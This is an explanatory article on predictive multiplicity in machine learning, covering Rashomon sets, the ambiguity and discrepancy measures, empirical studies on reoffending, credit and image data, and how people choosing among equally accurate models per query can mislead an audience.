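# Predictive multiplicity and selection among equally credible AI predictors

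## Why equally good models disagree about individual cases

Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally good models that give conflicting predictions for some cases. A bank can fit many models to the same past loans and find that they all make about the same number of mistakes, yet one predicts that an applicant will repay and another predicts that the same applicant won't. Researchers have found the effect in data on lending, employment and criminal reoffending, and in image recognition. It raises a question of honesty as well as accuracy, because someone who holds several such models, all fixed in advance, can wait for a question and then report whichever answer suits them without falsifying anything.

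### What a score can settle

A predictor is a fixed model that returns a probability or a yes/no answer for any query. A query is a single question or case, such as whether a given applicant will repay a loan. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit chance patterns in the data used to build it, which inflates its score on those data. Analysts therefore hold back part of the data during fitting and test the predictor by comparing its predictions with the known outcomes in that part. For yes/no answers, the usual score is accuracy, the share of cases the predictor gets right.

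Accuracy is an average that doesn't show which cases a model gets wrong. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model makes any errors, another model can in principle make the same number of errors about other people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives a small example in which two yes/no traits divide 100 people into four groups of 25. People with exactly one of the traits have a positive outcome, and everyone else has a negative one. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted traits and compares the sum with a cut-off, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four such classifiers reach that limit, and each gets a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate and would stay tied on more test cases of the same kind, but each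 person gets a wrong answer from exactly one of them.

Probabilities need a different score. The most common is the Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

- An applicant with a stated probability of 80% repays: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
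- An applicant with a stated probability of 30% defaults: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The Brier score over the two is 0.065.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

- Of 100 applicants rated at 70%, 70 repay: the predictor is calibrated at that level.
- Of 100 applicants rated at 70%, 55 repay: it overstates their chances.

Neither measure pins down the individual case. Suppose that a bank has 100 past applicants, and that they repaid as follows:

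| | Long at one address | Recently moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady salary | 25 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| No steady salary | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

One model uses only salary. It predicts a 90% chance of repayment for people with a steady salary, of whom 45 in 50 repaid, and 50% for the rest, of whom 25 in 50 did. Another model uses only the address and, by the symmetry of the table, also predicts either 90% or 50%. Both models are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.17. Yet an applicant with a steady salary who has just moved gets 90% from one and 50% from the other. If the bank lends at 75% and above, the two models lead to opposite decisions on half of all applicants. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) makes the general point that models can assign different probabilities to the same case and still be well calibrated on average. A model that used both facts would have a Brier score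 of 0.12, but an analyst who has recorded only one of them cannot build it.

### The Rashomon effect

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) uses the term "Rashomon effect" for the situation in which many different equations give about the same minimum error rate. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four people give contradictory accounts of the same killing. The paper's two cultures are data modelers, who assume a form for the process that generated the data, and a newer group who treat that process as a black box and judge a model by its predictions. Breiman sided with the newer group and used the Rashomon effect as part of the argument. If many different equations fit equally well, a good fit cannot show that one of them describes the real process. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) likewise concludes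 that data modelers could not determine which model had generated the data.

Breiman's simplest example is a regression that uses five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 such subsets, and generally many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. With decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes/no splits, Breiman could remove a random 2–3% of the training data and get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

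Breiman worried that equally good models could give different explanations. Two models can disagree about which variables matter and still return the same answer for every applicant. Marx and colleagues studied disagreement between the answers, because by 2020 many models were built only to predict, and their predictions affected people.

The formal object behind all this work is the Rashomon set. Let F be the class of models under consideration and L(f) the loss of a model f, meaning its measured error. Let L\* be the loss of the reference model, the one that an analyst with no stake in any particular case would have chosen (usually the best-scoring one). With a tolerance ε,

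R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L\* + ε }.

If the reference model errs on 20% of held-out cases and ε is 0.01, every model in F that errs on at most 21% belongs to the set. Definitions of the set vary. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) allows any benchmark fixed beforehand as the reference, even a flowchart already used in an emergency room. Marx and colleagues measure loss on the training data, while most later experiments use held-out data.

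*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the tolerance, ε, as a number that the practitioner chooses, either as an absolute value or as a percentage of the loss. Marx and colleagues argue that the model with the lowest measured error may not perform best in use, so ε should be large enough that the set probably contains the model that does. In practice, tolerances are set much more loosely. Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed ten percentage points below a best accuracy of 77.6%, so their set could include both a model that errs on 32 people in 100 and one that errs on 22. Other experiments allow three points or fewer, so rates of disagreement from different studies are not directly comparable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends as large a tolerance as the application permits because it gives more freedom to choose a model, but that freedom is just as useful to someone who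 already has a preferred answer.

Researchers can list the whole set of equally good models only for simple model types. The TreeFARMS algorithm can do this for small decision trees. When Frohnapfel and colleagues ran it on a dataset about reoffending, it returned more than two million trees. For neural networks, researchers train a pool of models and keep those that meet the performance threshold.

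### Where the different models come from

One cause is noise in the outcomes. Loan repayment, for example, depends on illnesses and layoffs that no application form records. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical work in which such noise enlarges the Rashomon set. The other causes are developers' choices. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes choices made for a known effect, choices made out of habit and purely arbitrary choices, and notes that most real choices mix the three.

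**Random seeds.** A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and there is no good reason to prefer one to another. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, only in dropout (switching off random units during training), or in all three. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy stayed near 86% in every pool, with a standard deviation of half a point or less. But at least two networks in the Rashomon set gave different answers on up to about half of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures, that share was typically below 20%. An image counts towards these figures even if only one network differs from the rest, so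 most of the networks may still have agreed on many of the counted images. On tabular data, varying the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the data order or dropout did, but those networks disagreed more. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how much its members disagree.

Equally good models can disagree because they were trained on different samples of data. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the correct label was a coin toss for half of the points, so a faithful Rashomon set would split evenly on those points. They trained 10,000 decision trees with varied settings and seeds on the same 8,000 points, and the trees behaved similarly even where the labels were random. A set of only 200 trees, each trained on its own random draw of 800 of those points, came close to the even split. So when models trained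 on the same dataset all agree on a case, their agreement is weak evidence that the case is clear.

Models can disagree because they use different features, which is the only difference between the salary model and the address model above. In an experiment on US employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues left out one of 13 features at random for each model. This produced fewer conflicts than resampling the people did, but leaving out one feature is a small change.

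Rudin and colleagues fitted seven kinds of model to 23 features from a dataset of the credit-scoring company FICO. Test accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, with a standard deviation of around two points for each model, so most of the differences are within the noise. The models still relied on different features. Scrambling the variable for revolving debt raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not change the loss of a two-layer additive model.

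**Hyperparameters** are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a tree. In *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity*, Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025) varied them for six types of model on 21 datasets and recorded the largest share of predictions that changed from the default settings. This share averaged 4% for nearest-neighbour models, which copy the outcomes of similar past cases, and 62% for the tree method XGBoost. The 62% figure overstates disagreement among equally good models, because the comparison includes settings that made the model worse. In a separate analysis, however, they found that on several datasets, models with identical scores varied widely in how many of their predictions differed from the default model's.

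**The calibration method.** Developers often calibrate a model by adjusting its raw scores with a curve fitted on held-back data, so that its stated probabilities better match observed frequencies. Several curves are in common use, and each can move a borderline applicant across the cut-off. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, compared three of them on nine credit datasets. For people in the rarer outcome class, good models contradicted the best model 13.8% of the time on raw scores, and between 8.4% and 9.8% of the time after calibration, depending on the curve. Calibration therefore usually reduces disagreement, but on the two datasets with 1,000 and 1,319 people, where the raw scores were already well calibrated, it increased both disagreement and calibration error. Cavus attributes this to fitting the curves on fewer than 300 cases.

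A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before the data come in. It multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis. The products, rescaled to sum to one, are the posterior. Suppose a bank has made four loans in a new town and three borrowers have repaid. An analyst whose prior treats all repayment rates as equally probable would estimate a 67% chance that the next applicant will repay. A more sceptical analyst, whose prior counts as much as ten earlier loans with only two repayments, would estimate 36%. After 400 loans and 300 repayments, their estimates would be 75% and 74%. The prior therefore matters when data are scarce, as they usually are for an unusual applicant.

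### Three meanings of "equally credible"

"Equally credible" can mean that two models have equal measured accuracy, are equally well calibrated, or have equal posterior probability. Two models can easily be equal in one of these senses but not in another. In the table of 100 applicants, a predictor that assigns 70% to everybody is as well calibrated as the salary model, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.21 against 0.17.

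Two models can be equally accurate and still have different posterior probabilities. Suppose eight of ten loan applicants repay. One model gives each applicant an 80% chance of repaying, and another gives each 60%. With a cut-off at 50%, both models predict that everyone will repay, so both are right eight times out of ten. But the 80% model gave the observed outcomes a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067, and the 60% model gave them 0.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 0.0027. An analyst who started with equal priors should now assign the models probabilities of 71% and 29%. After 100 applicants in the same proportion, the odds in favor of the 80% model would be more than 9,000 to 1, though the two models would still be equally accurate.

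Finer scores do not distinguish the salary model from the address model, because both have the same Brier score, calibration and likelihood. An analyst who thought the salary model was 80% probable and the address model 20% probable before seeing the data will have no reason to change those probabilities afterwards.

A Rashomon set ignores these weights. It counts every model within the tolerance equally, however improbable, and excludes all others. *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (2026) warns that a Bayesian who keeps only the models in the set risks understating the uncertainty. Marx and colleagues see a risk in the alternative, sampling models from a posterior and counting their conflicts, because the sample will miss some of the competing models. Test scores can support a claim that models are equally accurate and, with enough cases, equally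 calibrated. A claim that they have equal posterior probability also needs a prior. If nobody recorded the prior before the query arrived, the person making the claim can choose one afterwards that favours the answer they want.

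## How many cases a choice of model can change

Marx and colleagues introduced two measures of how many predictions the choice among equally good models can change. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases whose prediction changes when one other good model replaces the reference model. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one good model contradicts the reference model. The symbol f₀ denotes the reference model, R(ε) the Rashomon set at tolerance ε, and x₁ to xₙ the cases. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

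- Discrepancy = max over f in R(ε) of { (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)] }
- Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ { max over f in R(ε) of 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)] }

The formulas differ only in where the maximum is taken. Discrepancy requires the same model to produce all the changes, so it measures the power of one-off selection, in which one model is chosen and used for every query. Ambiguity allows a different model to produce each change, so it measures the power of query-by-query selection, in which a model is chosen for each query after seeing every model's answer. Ambiguity can never be smaller than discrepancy, because every case that a single model changes also counts towards ambiguity.

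The 100 people and four linear classifiers described earlier show how large the gap can be. Here they are in full, with 25 people in each row:

| Group | True outcome | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither trait | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Second trait only | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| First trait only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Both traits | no | yes | no | no | no |

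Each classifier is right about 75 people. Any two disagree about 50 people, the group that one gets wrong and the group that the other gets wrong. Discrepancy is therefore 50%, whichever classifier is the reference. Ambiguity is 100%, because every row contains both a yes and a no.

Suppose someone wants as many yes answers as possible. With one-off selection, they can get at most 75, by choosing A or D. If A is the reference model, switching to D changes 50 answers but leaves the number of yeses the same, because 25 people gain a yes and 25 lose one. With query-by-query selection, they can get a yes for everybody by using D for people with neither trait and A for the rest. Half of those answers are wrong, although each came from a classifier that is 75% accurate. Someone who always wants a no could get one for everybody using B and C. A chooser needs all four classifiers only if they might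 want either answer about any person.

Someone who wants to change fewer predictions loses less accuracy. If they use A for everyone except one person about whom A is right, they are right about 74 of the 100 people instead of 75. Each correct answer they change lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

Accuracy limits discrepancy because two models can give different yes/no answers about a case only if one of them is wrong. The share of cases on which they disagree therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues derive from this that discrepancy is at most twice the reference model's error rate plus the tolerance. In the example, this limit is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, and the classifiers reach it.

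High accuracy limits discrepancy but not ambiguity. *Rashomon Capacity* gives an extreme example with 1,000 people and a tolerance of one error. A rich enough class of models will contain, for each person, a model that is wrong about that person and nobody else. Measured against a perfect reference model, ambiguity is then 100% and discrepancy is 0.1%. So even when high accuracy means that choosing one model for all queries can change almost no answers, choosing a model separately for each query can still change any of them.

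To use that freedom, however, the chooser would need all 1,000 models. A committed set is a group of predictors that the actor fixes and records before knowing the queries, and it may be much smaller. Each model added to the reference model can change at most the share of cases given by the discrepancy, so k added models can change at most k times that share. A small committed set may therefore change far fewer cases than the ambiguity over the whole Rashomon set, which is the upper limit.

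### Measurements on reoffending data

In 2020, Marx and colleagues computed ambiguity and discrepancy for linear classifiers on eight US criminal justice datasets, with a tolerance of one percentage point. One dataset records whether each of 5,380 people scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, was arrested again. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7% of them. Discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%, so covering every case whose prediction could change would take at least three models besides the reference. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

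Marx and colleagues computed these figures with an optimisation program that searches the whole class of linear classifiers, rather than by training a pool of models and counting conflicts. For discrepancy, the program looks for the classifier within the tolerance that disagrees with the reference most often. For ambiguity, it takes one person at a time, finds the most accurate classifier that gives this person the opposite answer, and checks whether its error is within the tolerance.

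The same procedure could produce a credible model that gives a chosen prediction for a particular person. For one person who was predicted to reoffend by the reference model, it produced a classifier that predicted the opposite and had the same error rates as the reference model, 32.7% on the training data and 33.4% on the test data. Almost nobody else's prediction changed. An actor who has to fix the models before knowing the query cannot do this, and gets the wanted answer only if one of the recorded models happens to give it.

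In COMPAS data on rearrest for violent crime, competing models gave conflicting predictions for a larger share of African-Americans (an ambiguity of 72.9%) than of white people (37.2%). Adding a fairness criterion did not single out one model. Marx and colleagues used the data on all rearrests to look for the competing model with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and everyone else, and found 102 models within 1% of the best on that criterion.

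*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less conflict in a more recent study of RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build simple scoring models, which add up whole-number points for each risk factor. At a tolerance of one percentage point, they collected 78 models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of these people, so ambiguity was a little over 30%. Two models drawn at random gave the same answer 91% of the time.

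Singh and Castillo also calculated the lowest that the 91% average agreement could have been. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs disagree about that person. Average disagreement is greatest when errors are spread evenly across people. In the four-classifier example, exactly one model is wrong about each person, so three of the six pairs disagree and average agreement is 50%, the lowest possible for four models of that accuracy. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the test error of the study's basic scoring model, the minimum would be 54%. The observed 91% means the models mostly made the same mistakes.

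Singh and Castillo suggest that extra requirements kept the models alike. None of them could lower a person's score because of an adverse fact, and all had to have similar error rates across groups, whereas Marx and colleagues restricted only accuracy. The method of search probably matters too. A solver kept the 78 models while searching for small gaps between groups, and nobody searched, person by person, for a model that gave a different result. A full search of the same class could raise the 30% but not lower it. That figure is also the one that matters for deliberate selection, because someone choosing a model needs only one that gives a different result, however rarely two random models disagree.

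### How many models it takes to find the conflicts

Frohnapfel and colleagues measure disagreement about a single person with the conflict ratio, the share of models on the minority side. If 60 of 500 models predict no and the rest predict yes, the ratio is 0.12. A person with any ratio above zero counts towards ambiguity. On COMPAS data, ambiguity was 48% across 500 decision trees and 52% across the complete set of more than two million. Most of the conflict therefore appeared among 500 trees that any developer could train in the ordinary way.

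A large pool of models can also miss most of the multiplicity. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions on COMPAS data and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, while their full search found 44% and 17%. The 1,100 models differed only in how strongly the training penalised large coefficients, whereas Frohnapfel and colleagues varied both the training data and the settings. The two studies also used different model types and tolerances, but the variety of models seems to matter more than their number. *Rashomon Capacity* supports this with a procedure that builds a small set by repeatedly adding the model that most widens the spread of probabilities. On COMPAS data, ten neural networks chosen this way showed most of the spread among 163. A committed set can therefore be small and still give its owner a lot of choice.

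Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, found that small groups of models were enough to choose which cases a human should review. For each of several tasks, they adapted a pretrained language model many times with different random seeds and kept 100 versions whose error rates were within three percentage points of the lowest. They then averaged the probabilities from a random group of versions and sent a case to a human if the average was close to 50% or if small changes to the input moved the predictions. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, about 40% of errors escaped review with a single model, about 25% with groups of three and about 15% with all 100. Groups of ten gave most of the improvement.

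A sample of ten models can estimate an average well and still miss a rare prediction. If one model in 100 gives a different prediction from the others for a case, a random group of ten has only a 10% chance of including it. Someone who wants that prediction can make sure to keep that model. Banerjee and colleagues also point out that all the models can give the same wrong prediction.

### Probabilities instead of yes or no

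Yes/no answers can exaggerate or hide a disagreement between models. Probabilities of 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off, though they are almost the same. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example of a hidden disagreement, using 400 artificial cases. Two models with nearly equal scores give the same yes/no answer in every case, but in one case the first model estimates the risk at 9.3% and the second at 40.0%. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would offer an applicant with those two estimates very different rates depending on which model it used.

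They therefore define the viable prediction range of a case, which runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any good model gives it. Take the bank from the previous section, with one model that uses only salary and another that uses only address:

| Applicant | Salary model | Address model | Viable range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady salary, long at one address | 90% | 90% | 90% to 90% |
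| Steady salary, recently moved | 90% | 50% | 50% to 90% |
| No steady salary, long at one address | 50% | 90% | 50% to 90% |
| No steady salary, recently moved | 50% | 50% | 50% to 50% |

The range can include values that no available model produces. With these two models, a chooser can report 50% or 90% for the second applicant but not 70%.

To count conflicts between predicted probabilities, an analyst has to decide how large a difference matters. Ambiguity is then the share of cases for which at least one good model's probability differs from the reference model's by at least that much. Discrepancy is the largest share for which any single good model's probability differs by at least that much. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, both are 50% in the bank example. They are equal because there is only one alternative model.

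In real data the two measures can be very far apart. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used the same 20-point threshold and a tolerance of 1% on the training loss:

| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For sleep apnea, almost every patient has some good model that would change their prediction by 20 points, but switching from the reference model to any single alternative would change hardly any patients' predictions that much. Dividing ambiguity by discrepancy gives the minimum number of models someone would need to choose from to be able to change every changeable case. The minimum is about 80 for sleep apnea and about ten for each of the other two, though the number needed may be much higher.

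Changing the model most easily alters predictions for unusual cases and cases near the cut-off. In the breast cancer data, the predicted risk for every case that the reference model put between 45% and 55% could change by 20 percentage points or more, under a tolerance based on how well the models ranked cases by risk. In artificial data with a large group and a small one, conflicting predictions were more common in the small group. For rearrest, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African-Americans. Marx and colleagues found a different order for violent rearrest, so a group's exposure depends on the outcome and the measure.

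*Rashomon Capacity* condenses the spread of probabilities for one case into a single number. For a yes/no question it is 1 if all good models give the same probability, and 2 if one model is certain of yes and another is certain of no. For the bank applicant with probabilities of 90% and 50%, the calculation goes like this:

1. Give each model a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Find the compromise probability q that has the smallest weighted average distance from the models' probabilities. The distance from a probability p is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).
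3. Choose the weights that make this smallest average as large as possible. Here they are about 0.54 for the salary model and 0.46 for the address model. The compromise is 71.5%, and each model is 0.148 away from it.
4. Raise 2 to that power. The Rashomon capacity is 2^0.148 ≈ 1.11.

More models do not necessarily mean a higher capacity. Three models that give 45%, 50% and 60% have a capacity of 1.01, while two that give 85% and 10% have a capacity of 1.37. *Rashomon Capacity* proves that, for any one case, a set of models no larger than the number of possible answers is enough to give the full capacity. For a yes/no question, these are the two models at the ends of the viable range, and the pair may differ from case to case.

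Capacity values are hard to read as a measure of what someone choosing a model can do. If the bank lends at 75% and above, the choice of model decides whether this applicant gets the loan, even though a capacity of 1.11 looks negligible. The viable range shows this directly once the cut-off is known.

### What the measures leave out

All these measures depend on which models somebody considered. In the bank example, both models give 90% to applicants with a steady salary and a long-standing address, so the viable range for these applicants has zero width. That is only because nobody built a model that used both facts. Such a model would give them 100%, since all 25 repaid. Similarly, the 44% for COMPAS covers linear classifiers that use 18 features. Decision trees, neural networks or models with access to other records might give other people different predictions from the reference model.

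Sampling misses models even within the chosen class. *Rashomon Capacity* compared 100 neural networks trained from different random starts with a search that adjusts a trained network to push one case's probability as high or as low as the tolerance allows. The search found a wider spread of probabilities. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore treat conflict between models as proof that a case is contested, but do not treat agreement as proof that it is clear.

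When an actor has committed to a set of models, published figures can instead overstate the ambiguity. Only models trained before the commitment can answer a query, so the relevant figure is the ambiguity among the recorded models, which may be far below 44%. An auditor needs access to all of those models to calculate it.

The measures are also averages over a dataset, and real queries may differ from that dataset. If an actor mostly receives borderline or unusual cases, the choice of model can change a larger share of them than the average suggests. The measures also don't account for which answer the actor wants. In the four-classifier example, ambiguity is 100%, but if A is the reference model, someone who always wants a yes has a reason to switch for only 25 people.

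## Choosing the model after the question is known

An actor who has committed to several predictors cannot add a convenient one when a query arrives, but can still choose among those on record. Suppose the actor has recorded K predictors, f₁ to f_K, and then receives a query x. The actor runs every predictor on x, compares the results with the answer they want, and reports whichever comes closest. The audience sees only that answer. If s is the number of the predictor chosen for query x, the audience receives

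g(x) = fₛ(x).

In one-off selection, s is the same for every query, whereas in query-by-query selection it depends on the answers f₁(x) to f_K(x) and on what the actor wants.

Suppose the bank that lends at 75% and above recorded its salary model and its address model in January. In March a director's friend applies, with a steady salary and a recent move. The salary model gives 90% and the address model 50%, so the bank reports 90% and lends. In April a stranger applies with exactly the same details, and the bank reports 50% and refuses. An inspector who reruns the model the bank names in each case will get the reported number.

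### Other ways to get a wanted answer

Several other practices can produce a wanted answer, and they differ in what an inspector would find by rerunning the recorded models:

| Practice | What the actor decides after seeing the query | Result of a rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | The answer | The named model returns something else |
| Training or editing a model | The model | The model is not in the record |
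| Rewording | The question | The model returns the reported answer, but to a different question |
| One-off selection | Nothing | One model returns every reported answer |
| Query-by-query selection | Which recorded model to use | Some recorded model returns each reported answer |

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "adversarial multiplicity" for designing or searching for an equally good model that gives a desired output. In hard manipulation, the actor edits the parameters of a trained model. In soft manipulation, the actor runs many plausible training procedures and keeps a model that gives the desired output. Once the query is known, a committed set of models rules out both, because no new model can enter the record. The actor can still select a model from the frozen set for each query, which is a remaining form of soft manipulation. This last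 point is an inference, since the paper studies actors who can still build models when they know the target.

Rewording a query can change the answer even when only one model is available. A bank that dislikes the answer to "Will this applicant repay on time?" can ask "Will this applicant repay eventually?" instead, or leave a fact out of the application. Fixing the wording of queries in advance would prevent this, but the bank could still choose which model to use.

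### Choosing one model for a declared purpose

One-off selection can be valuable, which is a reason not to ban all choice among equally good models. Rudin and colleagues object to the standard practice of training a single model and deploying it. In their experience, people who can read a model are rarely satisfied with the first one, because they see fixable flaws. Under the standard practice, addressing each complaint requires reformulating the problem and training again. If the whole Rashomon set is stored, the user can instead search it for a model that meets the new requirement, such as that predicted risk should never fall as the number of missed payments rises. The interactive tool TimberTrek displays 1,365 small decision trees for the COMPAS data so that users can search them this way.

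The chosen model can also be much simpler than the alternatives. On the FICO credit data, Rudin and colleagues show a decision tree with seven leaves that is about 72% accurate, comparable to boosted trees and neural networks. They add that searching the set of equally accurate models can test a developer's claim that no fairer one exists.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) make a similar case in *Model Multiplicity*, but focus more on the people the model is used to judge. Among equally accurate models, a lender can choose the one that relies least on facts applicants cannot change, so that a rejected applicant has a realistic way to succeed next time. Or it can choose the one with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups. They argue that US credit law, as it stood in 2022, put pressure on lenders to do this, because a lender could be liable for a disparity that an equally accurate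 model would have avoided.

Black and colleagues also warn that developers can abuse this freedom by removing a controversial feature from a model and then looking for a version that makes the same discriminatory predictions without it. Their remedy begins with a "meta-rule", a written and justified list of criteria that any acceptable model must meet. A lender's meta-rule might require that the model be more than 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across groups. The true positive rate here is the share of people who would repay that the model correctly identifies.

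In all these cases the developer wants a property of the model as a whole, and then applies the model to everyone, including people whom another model would have treated better. The answers the developer looks at before choosing are about past or test cases. This defence fails if the developer already knows of a query that matters. Suppose a bank expects an application from its chairman's son and picks a model because it would approve him. The bank has then selected on his answer, even if it uses the model for every applicant and can truthfully call it the fairest available.

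### The argument that every answer is honest

Someone who selects query by query could defend the practice like this:

1. I fixed every model before the query arrived.
2. Every model is credible, because its measured performance is within the tolerance.
3. So every model's answer to the query is honest.
4. The answer I reported is one of those answers, so it is honest too.

The first two statements can be true. Step 3 is reasonable if "honest" means that nobody's interest in this query shaped the answer, and that the model's track record shows how far to trust it. Step 4 assumes that both of these things are also true of the reported answer, and that is where the argument fails. The reported answers come from g, a composite predictor that uses one model for one query and another for the next. The actor did not fix g before the queries arrived, and nobody measured its performance. Statements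 1 and 2 are true of each committed model and false of g. (The four steps and this reply to them are inference. Chou and colleagues make the narrower claim that interested parties can steer predictions at little or no cost in measured performance.)

The table of 100 past applicants shows what can happen to the track record. Both of the bank's models are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.17. Suppose the bank wants to lend as much as possible and always reports the higher of the two probabilities:

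- It reports 90% for 75 applicants, of whom 65 repaid, or 87%.
- It reports 50% for the other 25, of whom five repaid, or 20%.

The composite is no longer calibrated, but its Brier score improves to 0.15 because it happens to use both salary and address. If the bank always reports the lower probability, it gives 50% to 75 applicants, of whom 60% repaid, and the Brier score worsens to 0.19. Selection can therefore improve or worsen the score, and the audience could not have predicted which from the tests of the two committed models. In the four-classifier example, where the actor wanted a yes for everybody, accuracy fell from 75% to 50%.

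A fixed predictor returns the same answer whenever it receives the same query, so neither model alone could give the bank's friend a 90% chance of repaying and a stranger with identical details a 50% chance. A bank that chooses between the models after seeing who is applying can do this, because its preference becomes an extra input. Of the 50 past applicants about whom the two models disagree, 40, or 80%, repaid. If friends and strangers are equally reliable, the bank overstates its friends' chances by 10 percentage points and understates the strangers' by 30.

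Selection also changes how much the audience can learn from an answer. Suppose that half of all cases are truly yes, and that each of ten models correctly classifies 90% of the yes cases and 90% of the no cases. If the actor reports the answer of one model chosen in advance, a reported yes is right 90% of the time. Suppose instead that the actor wants a yes and reports one whenever any of the ten models returns it. If the models make their mistakes independently, at least one will return a wrong yes in 65% of the no cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a reported yes is right only 61% of the time. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the drop smaller, but an audience that doesn't know about the selection will still trust a reported yes too much.

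The argument also requires the premise that the choice of model for a query did not depend on the models' answers to that query or on the answer the actor wanted. If the bank tossed a coin to choose the model for each applicant, its expected Brier score would be 0.17, the same as for either model. The premise must rule out indirect dependence too. In the four-classifier example, a person's two traits determine every classifier's answer, so an actor who chooses a classifier based on those traits is in effect choosing based on the answers.

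An actor can also use the models' answers honestly by announcing beforehand how it will use them. If a bank commits to always reporting the lower of its two models' probabilities, it has committed to a single composite predictor, which anyone can test on past applicants.

### Two objections: defensible answers and plain lies

Each reported answer is defensible on its own. Both models had passed the same tests, so if they give different predictions for an applicant, the evidence does not settle the case, and 90% was as reasonable as 50%. But this does not justify basing the friend's and the stranger's letters on different models, because the bank's reason for trusting the salary model in March applied equally in April.

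Black and colleagues raise a related problem for one-off selection. A rejected applicant can ask why the lender used this model and not an equally accurate one that would have approved them. The lender cannot answer by citing accuracy, but it can cite a declared aim, because it can give that reason to every applicant. Someone who selects a model for each query has no such reason, because they chose each model for giving the answer they wanted. Cavus notes that actors can use multiplicity to pass off self-serving decisions as legitimate modelling choices.

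A stricter standard for credible models does not answer the objection either. Ganesh and colleagues require models in the Rashomon set to perform similarly on every metric the analyst names, not only accuracy. Each added metric can shrink the set and so reduce the number of queries for which the actor can select a preferred answer. But the actor can still choose between the remaining models wherever two of them disagree.

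The objection is partly right, because the deception depends on the audience not knowing that there was a choice. If the bank told the stranger, "Our two models give you 90% and 50%, and we have decided to use the lower figure," it might be treating the stranger unfairly, but it would not be misleading anyone.

Selecting a convenient model can be safer for a dishonest actor than lying. Most regulated settings require some disclosure, and a false statement there can bring severe penalties. An actor who searched for a convenient model can truthfully but vaguely call the process "model search". Chou and colleagues acknowledge that where nobody has to disclose anything, an actor can falsify outputs and has no need of multiplicity. They reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, together with 11 court rulings, and found that every setting required some documentation of models,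 but none required developers to register their procedure in advance. They conclude that current rules deter fabrication but would not catch selection.

A record of committed models could make this worse unless it also specifies which model answers which query. The actor can use the record to prove that a selected answer is genuine, and an audience may take that as proof that the answer is also representative.

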